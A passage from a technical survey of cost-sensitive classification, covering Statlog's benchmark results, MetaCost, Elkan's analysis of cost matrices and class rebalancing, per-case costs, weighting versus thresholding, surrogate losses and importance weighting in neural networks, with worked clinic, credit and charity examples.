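The method loses information when there are more than two classes, because it allows only one cost per true class, while a cost matrix can give a different cost for each way of misclassifying that class. The usual solution is to add up or average those costs. In the smudged-character example, reading a four as a nine costs 10 and reading it as an asterisk costs 2, which gives an average of 6. The average is also 6 for a nine, and 10 for an asterisk. Multiplying the posteriors of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 by these averages gives 2.7, 2.4 and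 1.5, so the machine prints "four", at an expected cost of 5.5, although the minimum-risk decision, "asterisk", has an expected cost of only 1.7.

### Statlog compares learners with a trivial rule

Ten years later, many learning programs still could not use a cost matrix. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994), in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, reported the results of Statlog, a European Community project that compared 23 algorithms on 22 datasets. Only three datasets had unequal costs, partly because some decision-tree programs could not handle them. The editors acknowledged that judging programs by average cost alone would penalize the machine-learning methods, and said they had used error rates instead for some datasets.

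One of the three datasets describes 1,000 people who applied for credit in Germany, of whom 700 were good risks and 300 were bad. Its providers suggested these costs:

| Decision | Bad risk | Good risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |
| Lend | 5 | 0 |

The second dataset covers heart disease, where missing the disease costs 5 and a false positive costs 1. The third covers patients with severe head injuries, and the task is to predict one of three outcomes: death or a vegetative state, severe disability, or good recovery. Predicting death for a patient who would recover costs 750, while the opposite error costs 75, because doctors wanted to focus on patients who could recover.

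Statlog compared each program with a default rule that makes the same decision in every case, whichever is cheapest on average. For the credit data, this means refusing everybody, at a cost of 0.70 per applicant. (The book describes the default as granting everybody credit, but that would cost 1.50.) These are some of the average costs:

| Method | Head injury | Heart disease | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
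| Same decision for everyone | 44.1 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Linear discriminant, with costs | 19.9 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression, with costs | 18.0 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| CART, with costs | 20.4 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| NewID, a decision tree without costs | 53.6 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| C4.5, a decision tree without costs | 82.6 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The two trees that ignored costs did worse than the default on all three datasets. On the credit data, C4.5, one of the most widely used learning programs of the time, misclassified only 27.3% of applicants, while refusing everybody misclassifies 70%. Its error rate and average cost together imply that it refused about 95 good risks and lent to about 178 of the 300 bad ones. The loans to bad risks account for about nine-tenths of its total cost.

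These results are good evidence that ignoring costs can make a learned classifier worse than no classifier. They do not show that decision trees are bad at such problems, because CART, which is also a decision tree, beat the default every time. Using costs did not guarantee success either. Naive Bayes, a statistical method that treats the measurements as independent within each class, had the lowest cost of all on the heart data, at 0.374, but its cost on the credit data was 0.703, slightly higher than the cost of refusing every applicant.

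Most of the statistical methods estimated probabilities without regard to costs and used the cost matrix only for the final decision. Michie and colleagues name two programs, SMART and DIPOL92, that could use costs during training as a standard feature. Both beat the default on all three datasets, but neither did as well as the linear discriminant on any of them.

The head-injury figures understate the real costs for every method. About 40% of the values in that dataset were missing, and the project replaced each one with the median for the patient's true class. This gave the programs information about the true class that no doctor would have for a new patient.

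Lenders could seldom say what their errors cost. Michie and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to assume that the ratio of the cost of a bad loan to the cost of a lost customer equals the ratio of good risks to bad ones. Under that assumption, the maximum-likelihood rule has the lowest expected cost. For the German applicants, with 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, the cost ratio would be about 2.3, less than half the 5 that the data's providers suggested.

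Other researchers were meanwhile building costs into rule learners. Pazzani, Merz and colleagues (1994), in *Reducing Misclassification Costs*, introduced Reduced Cost Ordering, which produces a decision list. The order of the rules matters because the first one that applies to a case decides its class. If a loan applicant satisfies both "has savings, so lend" and "has missed payments, so refuse", putting the second rule first avoids more bad loans but turns away more good customers. They also introduced a method for pruning such lists to reduce costs without overfitting the training data. They tried one of CART's ways of building costs into a tree as well, with negative results.

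### MetaCost

Adapting every learning program separately takes a lot of work. In 1999 Pedro Domingos published MetaCost, a procedure that makes any classifier take account of costs without changing the program that learns it. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random samples from the training examples, with replacement, and train a classifier on each. This is the technique known as bagging.
2. For each training example x, average the classifiers' estimates of the probability of each class j, which gives an estimate of P(j | x).
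3. Replace the example's label with the decision a that has the lowest conditional risk, Σⱼ C(a, j) P(j | x).
4. Train one ordinary classifier on the relabelled examples.

Suppose the clinic applies MetaCost to 1,000 people whose condition it knows, and that the averaged probabilities are accurate. MetaCost relabels everyone who scores above 0.60 as "ill" and everyone else as "healthy". This changes the labels of about 247 healthy people to "ill" and 8 ill people to "healthy". The changed labels are wrong as diagnoses, but they are the decisions with the lowest expected cost. A program trained only for accuracy on the relabeled data will learn the minimum-risk rule.

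Relabelling works with any number of classes and any cost matrix, so it avoids the averaging that altered priors require. In the smudged-character example, MetaCost would change the label to "asterisk", the class that the minimum-risk rule chooses.

Domingos tested MetaCost with C4.5RULES, a rule-learning program, on a large collection of benchmark datasets. He compared it with C4.5RULES alone and with two forms of stratification, one duplicating examples of classes with high misclassification costs and the other discarding examples of classes with low ones. MetaCost almost always reduced costs substantially compared with all three. He generated many of the costs at random, so the results cover varied conditions but give little indication of how much a particular clinic or bank would save.

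MetaCost's fourth step is optional in principle, because one can classify new cases directly with the averaged probabilities from the second step. According to Waikato's *Metacost*, the documentation for a version of the procedure in a machine-learning software package, the two approaches should give similar results, but MetaCost produces a single classifier that is faster to use and can be easier to read. However, *Cost-Sensitive Classification Using Decision Trees, Boosting and MetaCost* reports that this final classifier keeps only part of the performance of the group of classifiers that relabelled the data.

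*When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* (Margineantu, 2000) tested cost-sensitive methods on an artificial problem with two measurements and five classes, using two sets of class frequencies and three random cost matrices. MetaCost and direct use of averaged probabilities did not differ significantly, and both beat a decision tree trained on examples weighted by their average cost. Margineantu took this as proof that stratification is a poor way to use costs, which is too strong a conclusion from one artificial problem. Both better methods also averaged many trees at some stage, while the weighted method trained only one, so the averaging may explain part of their advantage.

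### What makes a cost matrix reasonable

These methods all take the cost matrix as given. Elkan examined the matrix itself and showed how to detect one that makes no sense. A two-class matrix is reasonable if misclassifying a case always costs more than classifying it correctly:

C(+, −) > C(−, −) and C(−, +) > C(+, +)

Both c_FP and c_FN must be greater than zero. If only c_FP is zero or less, deciding "positive" never costs more than deciding "negative", so the best policy is to call every case positive. If only c_FN is zero or less, the best policy is to call every case negative.

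Elkan compares the rows of the cost matrix, for any number of classes. If one row's cost is at least as high as another's for every true class, the first row dominates the second, and a classifier never needs to choose the first row's decision. Suppose the clinic could also ask people to return in a month, at a cost of 21 if they are ill and 1 if they are healthy. Treating them immediately costs 0 if they are ill and 1 if they are healthy, so asking them to return is never better.

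Comparing rows in pairs does not detect every useless decision. A perfect second test that costs the clinic 0.96 costs less than calling an ill person healthy and less than calling a healthy person ill, so its row dominates neither of the others. The clinic should still never order it, because its cost exceeds 0.95, the limit for a worthwhile reject option.

### The fault in the German credit table

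Elkan found a mistake in the credit cost table that Statlog had used. If a bank refuses an applicant, no money changes hands, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan, so the two entries in the "refuse" row should be equal. The table instead has 0 for a bad risk and 1 for a good one. The 1 is profit that the bank gave up by not lending, while the 5 for accepting a bad risk is money that it lost.

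He tests the accounts on two groups of four customers. In the first, the bank lends to one good risk and one bad risk, and refuses one of each. It gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so its assets fall by 4. In the second, it lends to four good risks, who all repay, so its assets rise by 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but in the table the groups' costs are 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

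A consistent table counts every entry from the bank's position before it decides:

| Decision | Bad risk | Good risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Lend | 5 | −1 |

Elkan recommends recording benefits instead of costs because people find it easier to measure every entry from the same baseline when they ask how much better or worse off each outcome leaves them.

The mistake distorts the accounts but does not change any decision. With a bad risk as the positive class, c_FN is 5 and c_FP is 1 in both tables, so the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of being a bad risk exceeds 1/6. The tables differ by 1 for every good risk, whatever the bank decides. The second group of customers has two more good risks than the first, which accounts for the missing 2 in the comparison between them. When a bank compares two ways of handling the same applicants, the extra amount is the same for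 both and cancels out.

Elkan noticed that rescaling and shifting a two-class matrix, which change no decision, can fix two of its entries at 0 and 1. This leaves two free numbers, yet a single number, the probability threshold, determines the decision rule. By the same reasoning, one of the two free numbers is redundant, because adding a different constant to each column also changes no decision.

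Statlog's ranking of the algorithms therefore stands, but the corrected table is easier to interpret. Each average cost falls by 0.70, the share of good risks, so refusing everybody now costs nothing. The linear discriminant makes a profit of 0.165 per applicant, where 1 is the profit on a good loan, and C4.5 makes a loss of 0.285. Only the ten algorithms that beat the default rule on these data would have made the bank money.

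### Rebalancing the training examples

A user who has a reasonable cost matrix but a program that maximizes accuracy can change the proportions of the classes in the training data. Programmers already did this in the 1990s, but according to Elkan nobody had published the general formula. Suppose that the program decides "positive" above a probability of t₀, which is usually one half, and the user wants the threshold to be t. The user should multiply the number of negative examples by

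[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

The clinic's threshold is 1/21, so t/(1 − t) is 1/20, and with t₀ at one half the second factor is 1. The clinic should therefore keep the records of one healthy person in twenty. If it has records of 100 ill and 900 healthy people, it should train the program on all 100 of the ill and a random 45 of the healthy. Ill people then make up 69% of the training data, the same figure as CART's altered prior. The clinic could also keep every record and either give each healthy person a weight of 1/20, if the program accepts weights, or include each ill person 20 times.

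The proof depends on a second theorem, about what happens to a posterior when a class becomes more or less common. Let p be a case's posterior probability of being positive when the positive class has a base rate, or prior, of b. If the base rate changes to b′ and nothing changes within each class, the new posterior is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of a class divided by the probability of the other:

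p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] × [(1 − b)/b]

Since the likelihood ratio stays the same, only the prior odds in the formula change. At the clinic, where one person in ten is ill, a score of 2 gives a 45% probability of illness. At a hospital where half the patients are ill, the same score gives 88%.

Rebalancing the training data can therefore give the clinic the right cutoff from a program with a threshold of one half. A person at the clinic's threshold has odds of illness of 1 to 20. Removing 19 of every 20 healthy people from the training data multiplies everyone's odds by 20, so this person's odds become even, a probability of one half.

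The year before, Margineantu had published a similar correction, which multiplies each posterior by the class's new prior and divides it by the old one. For the person who scored 2, this gives 2.25 for "ill" and 0.31 for "healthy". These cannot be probabilities, since 2.25 is greater than 1. The error arises because the derivation assumes that the overall distribution of scores stays the same when the class frequencies change, which is generally false. The ratio of the two values is still right, so the decision is too, and dividing each value by their sum gives the correct probability of 88% for "ill".

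A program trained on rebalanced data no longer gives realistic probabilities. A user who forgets this may apply the costs twice, first by removing healthy people from the training data and then by lowering the threshold to 1/21. The clinic's cutoff would fall from 0.60 to −0.90, and it would classify 82% of healthy people as ill. The average cost would be 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the maximum-likelihood rule, which ignores costs.

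### Why Elkan advised leaving the data alone

Elkan proved how to rebalance the data but advised against doing so for two common kinds of learner. He recommended instead training on the original examples, estimating probabilities, and choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost.

His argument is simplest for Bayesian methods, which model each class separately and combine the models with priors. Removing healthy people does not change the true distribution of scores among healthy people, so the only intended effect is on the prior, which a user can change directly. Removing data also makes the model less reliable. Cutting the healthy group from 900 people to 45 raises the standard error of the clinic's estimate of their average score from 0.03 to 0.15.

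Naive Bayes also double-counts information that two measurements share, so its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1. It still usually ranks cases in the right order, so Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by trial on labelled data instead of relying on the formula. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, later proposed this method for any classifier that estimates probabilities.

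For decision trees, Elkan treats growing and pruning separately. He proves that the proportions of the classes have no effect on which question a tree asks if the program measures impurity by √(p(1 − p)). For each answer a, the impurity multiplied by the probability of that answer is

P(a) √( P(+ | a) P(− | a) ) = √( P(+) P(−) ) × √( P(a | +) P(a | −) )

The first factor on the right contains the class proportions but is the same for every question, so only the second factor affects the choice. That factor depends only on how the members of each class are divided among the answers. Other measures, including the Gini index, lack this property, but Elkan expected rebalancing to have little effect on them because all the measures have similar shapes.

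The choice between tests A and B is an exception. The square-root measure ranks test A higher at every cost ratio, although test B has the lower cost at the clinic's ratio. With altered priors, the Gini index ranks the two tests correctly. A larger tree could use both tests, so their order would matter less, and Elkan's argument is therefore stronger for large trees than for small ones.

Pruning removes branches that seem to reflect accidents of the training data, and it is very sensitive to class proportions. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes away the whole tree and puts every case in the common class. The result may be accurate, but it is useless if missing a rare case is a serious error. Elkan recommends smoothing the probabilities at the leaves instead of pruning. The Laplace correction, a standard way to do this, replaces the proportion k/n of positive examples in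 a leaf with (k + 1)/(n + 2). *Pruning Decision Trees with Misclassification Costs* found that the correction improved every pruning method tested.

Smoothing can change the decision when the threshold is low. A leaf with 10 healthy people and no ill ones gives a raw probability of illness of 0, which the Laplace correction raises to 1/12, or 8%. The clinic's threshold is about 5%, so it would treat everyone who reached this leaf. The correction pulls estimates from small samples towards one half, which is too high when only one person in ten is ill. Pulling the estimate towards 10% with the same strength gives a probability of 1.7%, and the clinic would send these people home.

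*Cost-Sensitive Classification Using Decision Trees, Boosting and MetaCost* found that trees that used costs during training did better than ordinary trees that used them only in the final decision. This result is evidence against following Elkan's advice to leave the data alone when training trees, and it is consistent with the example of tests A and B.

### Costs that differ from case to case

A bank does not lose the same amount on every fraudulent card payment. Elkan gives an illustrative table of benefits in which the size of the payment, x dollars, appears in two of the entries:

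| Decision | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +20 | −20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Refusing a fraudulent payment has a benefit because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer. If fraud is the positive class, c_FN is x + 20 and c_FP is 0.02x + 20. The bank should refuse the payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

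This threshold is 40% for a payment of $10, 15% for $100 and 3.8% for $1,000. It never falls below about 2%, because the bank's earnings on legitimate payments grow with their size too. A bank that used the $100 threshold for every payment would approve a $1,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud and lose $82 on average, whereas refusing it would lose only $16.

Here the bank knows the cost before it decides, but a charity that mails requests for donations does not know how much each person would give, so it has to estimate the amount as well as the probability of a gift. If a letter costs $0.68, the charity should write to someone who would give $5 only if the chance of a gift exceeds 13.6%. For someone who would give $50, the threshold is 1.4%. The two estimates can be hard to combine, because the people most likely to give may tend to give less. The charity also knows the amounts only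 for people who gave, and these people may not resemble those who did not give.

In 2003 Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe published a way to learn such decisions without estimating either quantity. Give each training example a number c, the extra cost of misclassifying that particular case. The average cost of a classifier is then the average of c over all examples, counting only those it gets wrong. Now select examples with probability proportional to c. On the selected examples, the classifier's expected error rate is

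(average of c × [1 if wrong, 0 if right]) / (average of c)

The denominator does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier with the fewest errors on the selected examples has the lowest average cost on the original ones. Any program that maximizes accuracy can search for it.

Zadrozny and her co-authors kept each example with probability c/Z, where c is the cost of misclassifying it and Z is at least as large as the highest cost in the data. In the clinic's case, Z can be 20, so the procedure keeps every ill person and, on average, one healthy person in twenty, as Elkan's theorem requires. It never includes an example twice, whereas duplicating costly examples can lead a program to treat one unusual person as a well-established pattern.

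Selecting so few examples wastes information, so Zadrozny and her co-authors repeated the process many times, trained a classifier on each selection and combined the results. They called this method "costing" and tested it on data from a 1998 contest to choose recipients for a veterans' charity's mailing. Only about 5% of people on the list gave anything, and the gifts ranged from $1 to $200. Someone who gave $200 was almost 300 times as likely to be kept as someone who gave nothing, and each selection contained fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 95,000 training records.

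A program can be right about 95% of the people in these data by predicting that nobody will give, but the charity would then mail nobody and raise nothing. Mailing everyone in the test data would have made a profit of $10,560, and the contest's winning entry made $14,712. Costing with C4.5 trees made less than $10,000 from a single selection but about $15,000 from 200 selections combined. That is only about $300 more than the contest winner, a difference that two large gifts could account for.

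### When the gains were large and when they were small

Accounting for costs brought the largest gains over programs designed only for accuracy. C4.5's decisions on the German applicants lost money, and a charity that followed the most accurate predictions would never have sent a letter. In both cases the probability threshold was far below one half, and the measurements left many cases uncertain. Accounting for costs would have helped little if the costs had been equal or the classes had hardly overlapped.

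Differences between methods that all used costs were usually smaller. On the German data, the linear discriminant and logistic regression, which used costs only in the final decision, had misclassification costs within 1% of each other. DIPOL92, which used costs in training, had a misclassification cost about 12% higher than either. Boosting trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong, and several researchers had altered these weights to reflect costs. In *A Comparative Study of Cost-Sensitive Boosting Algorithms*, Ting (2000) found that all of these versions improved greatly when the class with the lowest expected cost was chosen at the end, so changing the training alone had not been enough.

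The gain is also smaller when compared with a program trained on equal numbers of each class. Many researchers balanced their data this way because they thought programs learned better from it, without considering costs. But a program that maximizes accuracy on balanced data approximates the maximum-likelihood rule. For the clinic, balancing would lower the average cost from 1.095 to 0.460, achieving 92% of the minimum-risk rule's saving. Balancing works so well there because the rare class is also the costly one to misclassify. If the clinic's two errors cost the same, balancing would raise the average cost from 0.070 to 0.159.

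## Whether costs belong in training or only in the decision, 2003–2026

Elkan advised users to train a model on the original examples and apply the costs only when making the final decision. Later research mostly supports this advice when the model can represent the true probabilities. When the model is too simple to represent them, also using the costs in training can lower the cost of its decisions.

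The clinic can use either thresholding or weighting. With thresholding, it fits a model by ordinary maximum likelihood and treats everyone whose estimated probability of illness exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. With weighting, it multiplies each person's term in the log-likelihood by the cost of misclassifying that person, so an ill person counts 20 times as much as a healthy one. It then treats everyone whose estimate exceeds one half. Weighting has nearly the same effect as rebalancing the training examples.

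### Thresholding with a correct model

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that thresholding reaches the lowest possible cost if the family of models contains the true posterior and the sample is large enough for the fitted model to come close to it. Maximum-likelihood fitting then recovers the true posterior, and comparing it with the threshold is the minimum-risk rule.

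Thresholding can succeed even if the model is only roughly right, as long as its estimates fall on the correct side of the threshold. Dmochowski and colleagues credit this point to the econometricians Graham Elliott and Robert Lieli, who studied lending decisions.

If the model is correct, weighting leads to the same decisions as thresholding, because it multiplies everyone's estimated odds of illness by 20, as Elkan's rebalancing does. But it uses the data less efficiently. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective size of a weighted sample as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With a weight of 20 for each of the 100 ill people and 1 for each of the 900 healthy people, the clinic's 1,000 records would be worth only about 206 equally weighted ones. The clinic would also have to refit the model whenever the costs changed, which thresholding avoids.

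### A model that is too simple

Suppose a specialist clinic with the same costs sorts its patients into three equally large groups, with low, middle and high scores. It fits a logistic regression, which assumes that the log odds of illness rise by the same amount from low to middle as from middle to high. In fact the first step is much larger than the second, so the model is misspecified. These are the results with unlimited data, after dividing the weighted model's odds by 20 to make them comparable:

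| Score | True probability of illness | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| Middle | 30% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| High | 50% | 54.1% | 62.9% |

The clinic should send the low group home, because 2% is below the threshold of 4.8%. The ordinary fit estimates 6.1% for that group, so a clinic applying the threshold treats everyone, at an average cost of 0.727 per person. The weighted fit estimates 3.7%, so the clinic sends the group home and the average cost falls to 0.533, the lowest possible.

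Weighting helps here because a straight line cannot match all three groups. The weights make the line more accurate for the low group, where the decision is close, and less accurate for the high group, where an estimate of 63% instead of 50% does not change the decision.

Weighting does not always produce the best decisions, though. If the low group's true probability were 4%, still just below the threshold, the weighted fit would estimate it at 5.5%. Both methods would then treat the group, even though a straight line could send only that group home. The mistake would be less serious, at 0.16 per person in the group.

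The clinic could also improve the model, for instance by estimating each group's probability separately. Thresholding those probabilities would then give the right decisions at every cost ratio. This is easy with three groups, but with dozens of measurements, a model flexible enough to be correct may need more data than the clinic has.

### What Dmochowski and colleagues found

Dmochowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with two measurements and two equally common classes. The classes are normally distributed with different covariances, so the ideal boundary is a curve, but the designer allows only straight lines. The first measurement varies more in the positive class and the second varies more in the negative class. When false positives are extremely costly, the best line classifies people as positive only if their first measurement is very high. When false negatives are extremely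 costly, the best line classifies people as negative only if their second measurement is very high. These two lines are at right angles. Changing the threshold moves a single diagonal line without rotating it, so it cannot produce either one. Anderson and Bahadur had described the same geometry in 1962.

To find the best line for each cost ratio, Dmochowski and colleagues tried to minimize the average cost on the training examples. That average jumps whenever an example changes sides, so they replaced each jump with a smooth curve. Write y for the true class, +1 or −1, and f for the model's log odds in favour of "positive". An error costs 1 before weighting, and the smoothed version of that cost is 1/(1 + e^(yf)). This satisfies

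1/(1 + e^(yf)) ≤ ln(1 + e^(−yf))

The right-hand side is the example's negative log-likelihood. Multiplying both sides by the example's cost and averaging shows that the weighted negative log-likelihood is never below the smoothed average cost. The weighted negative log-likelihood is also convex for a linear model, so a descent algorithm reaches its minimum. The smoothed cost can have many local minima, and Dmochowski and colleagues restarted their search 100 times to look for the best one.

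The bound is weaker than its description as tight suggests, because it applies to the smoothed cost, not the actual one. An example just on the wrong side of the boundary has an actual cost of 1 but a negative log-likelihood of only 0.69. Dividing the negative log-likelihood by 0.69 would give a bound on the actual cost. The bound is also loose for confident errors. With log odds of 5 in favour of the wrong class, the smoothed cost is 0.99 and the negative log-likelihood is 5.01. A few such errors can distort a weighted fit out of proportion to their cost.

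Their experiments support weighting better than the bound does. On simulated normal data, no method that used costs in training reliably found the best direction from 10 examples. With large samples, the smoothed-cost method approached the best line, but the cost of thresholding was not much higher, because most of its additional errors were the less costly kind.

They also tested linear models on five real datasets with artificial costs. On the two smallest, with 306 and 748 cases, using costs in training brought no substantial benefit. On two with 19,020 and 32,561 cases, the smoothed-cost method clearly beat both thresholding and MetaCost. On a set of 41,438 brain recordings, only 830 of them positive, weighting did almost as well as the smoothed-cost method.

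The last test used 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank, with profits that depended on the size and terms of each loan. Thresholding earned an average of 3.0 Deutschmarks per applicant, weighting 19.8 and the smoothed-cost method 21.2. The standard errors were between 12 and 18 marks. Dmochowski and colleagues report that both alternatives beat thresholding significantly. But they used a sign test, which counts how often one method did better and ignores the size of the difference, so the result does not establish that the average profit was higher.

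They conclude that weighting is generally the best method, and their results support this for linear models trained on thousands of examples. They agree that a richer model with thresholding would be optimal given unlimited data.

### Surrogate losses

A surrogate loss is a function that a program minimizes in place of the actual cost because it is easier to minimize. Examples include the negative log-likelihood and the hinge loss, the larger of 0 and 1 − yf, which support vector machines use. A surrogate is useful only if minimizing it leads to good decisions. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how a surrogate loss relates to the error rate when all errors cost the same. Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended the theory to unequal costs.

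Let L₊(f) be the surrogate loss for a positive example with score f and L₋(f) the loss for a negative one. The classifier decides "positive" when f is above zero. If both functions are convex and have a slope at zero, minimizing the surrogate gives the minimum-risk rule for the probability threshold t exactly when

L₊′(0) < 0, L₋′(0) > 0 and t L₊′(0) + (1 − t) L₋′(0) = 0

For a person with posterior p, the slope of the expected loss at a score of zero is p L₊′(0) + (1 − p) L₋′(0). The condition makes this slope zero when p equals t. When p is above t, the slope is negative, so raising the score above zero reduces the loss and the best score is positive. When p is below t, the best score is negative.

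Weighting an ordinary surrogate by the costs meets the condition. For example, the slopes of the negative log-likelihood at zero are −½ and ½ for the two classes. The clinic's weights of 20 and 1 change them to −10 and ½, and (1/21)(−10) + (20/21)(½) = 0.

Some designers had also changed the scale of the score for one class, usually without a theory. In these "uneven margin" losses, a positive example has loss φ(f) and a negative one has loss βφ(−γf), where φ is an ordinary surrogate. Scott's condition then requires βγ to equal c_FP/c_FN, which is 1/20 for the clinic. A designer who sets β to 1/20 to match the costs but also sets γ to 2 gets a product of 1/10, so the program learns the rule for a cost ratio of 10 instead of 20.

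*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses Scott's result to justify learning from data in which some labels are wrong. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) applies cost-weighted losses to fairness goals.

Scott's theory does not settle the choice between weighting and thresholding, because it assumes that the program can choose any function of the measurements. In the example with a 4% low group, the weighted log-likelihood meets his condition, yet the straight line that optimizes it is not the one with the lowest cost. The log-likelihood also yields probabilities, whereas the hinge loss yields only a decision for one cost ratio.

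### When the probabilities are wrong

Thresholding needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. In the original screening example, a person who scores 1 has a 10% probability of illness. If the model's estimate is 2%, the clinic sends the person home at an expected cost of 2.0, compared with 0.9 for treatment. This can happen even if the model ranks everyone perfectly by risk.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* gives an example of an overconfident model. A decision tree divides patients into three equal groups, whose true probabilities of arthritis are 15%, 40% and 75%. A false negative costs twice as much as a false positive, so the minimum-cost threshold is one third. With accurate probabilities, lowering the threshold from one half to one third changes the decision for the middle group and reduces the average cost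 from 0.450 to 0.383. The paper reports a saving of 17.4%, but it divides by the lower cost; the saving is 14.8% of the original cost.

The overconfident model in the example triples all log odds, so it gives the middle group a probability of 23% instead of 40%. That is below both thresholds, so lowering the threshold saves nothing. The numbers are invented, but models that fit their training data too closely do tend to give probabilities that are too extreme.

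Recalibration can fix this. The user takes labelled cases that the model has not seen and fits a simple formula that converts its outputs into better probabilities. A common choice is

corrected log odds = a + b × reported log odds

The number a corrects probabilities that are too high or too low on average, and b corrects ones that are too extreme or too moderate. For the overconfident tree, a is 0 and b is one third, which turns 23% back into 40% and restores the whole saving.

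This formula cannot correct the specialist clinic's logistic regression, because stretching and shifting a straight line only gives another straight line, and the clinic already has the line with the highest likelihood. A more flexible recalibration would work, such as replacing each estimate with the share of people given that estimate who turned out to be ill, because the model ranks the three groups correctly and only its probabilities are wrong. In Dmochowski and colleagues' example with two measurements, the line points in the wrong direction, so the ranking is wrong too. Weighting or a better model can correct the ranking, but recalibrating the scores cannot.

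### Balancing classes distorts probabilities

Many researchers balance their training data simply because one class is rare. They may discard common cases or duplicate rare ones, and they often use SMOTE, which creates artificial cases between existing rare ones.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods with logistic regression. They used data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. Balancing left the AUC at about 0.8 but made the models overstate the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. Elkan's theorem predicts a factor of 4.2, the ratio of benign to malignant tumours in the training data.

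Balancing seemed to help at a threshold of 50%, where it raised the share of cancers detected from about 30% to about 70%. But lowering the original models' threshold to 19% had much the same effect without changing their probabilities. A doctor who applied a threshold of 30% or more to a balanced model would have done worse, in net benefit, than one who treated nobody.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations, and again balancing did not systematically improve the AUC. When only 1% of people had the disease, it overstated the odds about 90-fold or more. Refitting the constant a corrected the average error in nearly every case, but SMOTE in particular still produced probabilities that were too extreme.

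The pattern holds for other kinds of model. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained a range of models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing changed the AUC by 0.01 or less on average and raised the Brier score by 0.03 to 0.08. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, discarding healthy people left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. AUC clearly improved only for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91, while the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

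Studies disagree about how well recalibration repairs the damage from balancing. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations from 2025 in which it repaired the damage only partly. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, a model trained with SMOTE had a Brier score of 0.180. Recalibration lowered this to 0.123, almost the same as the 0.122 of a model trained without SMOTE, so balancing and then recalibrating did not improve the score.

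This is strong evidence against balancing data by default, but weaker evidence against weighting by cost when a model is too simple. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated their data from a logistic formula, so their model was correct and its form had no error for weighting to reduce. They did not test weights in the loss. Both studies also judged ranking mainly by the AUC, which covers all thresholds and so could obscure an improvement near the threshold that matters.

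### Weights fade in large neural networks

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weighting one class more heavily than the other had a large effect on such networks early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Eventually most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones, even with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other.

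Highleyman's hyperplanes had a similar problem, since a boundary that makes no errors on the training examples has no cost there, whatever the errors cost. But a network minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which never quite reaches zero, so one might expect the weights to keep some influence. Suppose an example is on the correct side with log odds of m. When m is large, its loss is about e^(−m), and a weight of 20 changes this to

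20 e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 3.0))

The weight has the same effect as moving the example 3.0 units closer to the boundary. This matters a great deal early in training, when typical log odds are around 3. But the network can keep reducing its loss by making all the log odds larger, and when they reach 100, a shift of 3 hardly affects the boundary's position.

Xu, Ye and Ruan developed a formal theory of this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, can restore some of the effect. Stopping training early also preserves some of it. Byrd and Lipton found no such benefit from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

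Weighting one class 20 times as heavily in training does not guarantee that the network's decisions will reflect a cost ratio of 20. The effective ratio depends on the length of training and the strength of regularization, which have nothing to do with the harm of an error. Thresholding avoids this dependence, but it needs good probabilities, and a network that fits its training data perfectly is likely to be overconfident. The designer should recalibrate such a network on separate data before applying the threshold.

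### One predictor for many costs

Weighting adapts a simple model to one cost ratio, while thresholding lets one model serve every cost ratio but can fail if that model is wrong. Omniprediction aims to combine these advantages. In 2021 Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues defined an omnipredictor as a single predictor that users with different loss functions can convert into decisions. For every loss in a given family, the decisions must be nearly as good as those of the best rule in some comparison class, such as all straight-line rules. This guarantee does not require the true posterior to belong to any simple family.

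For two classes, a short argument shows how this is possible. Let y be 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one, and let d be 1 if a rule treats the person and 0 if not. The cost is

c_FN y + d [c_FP − (c_FP + c_FN) y]

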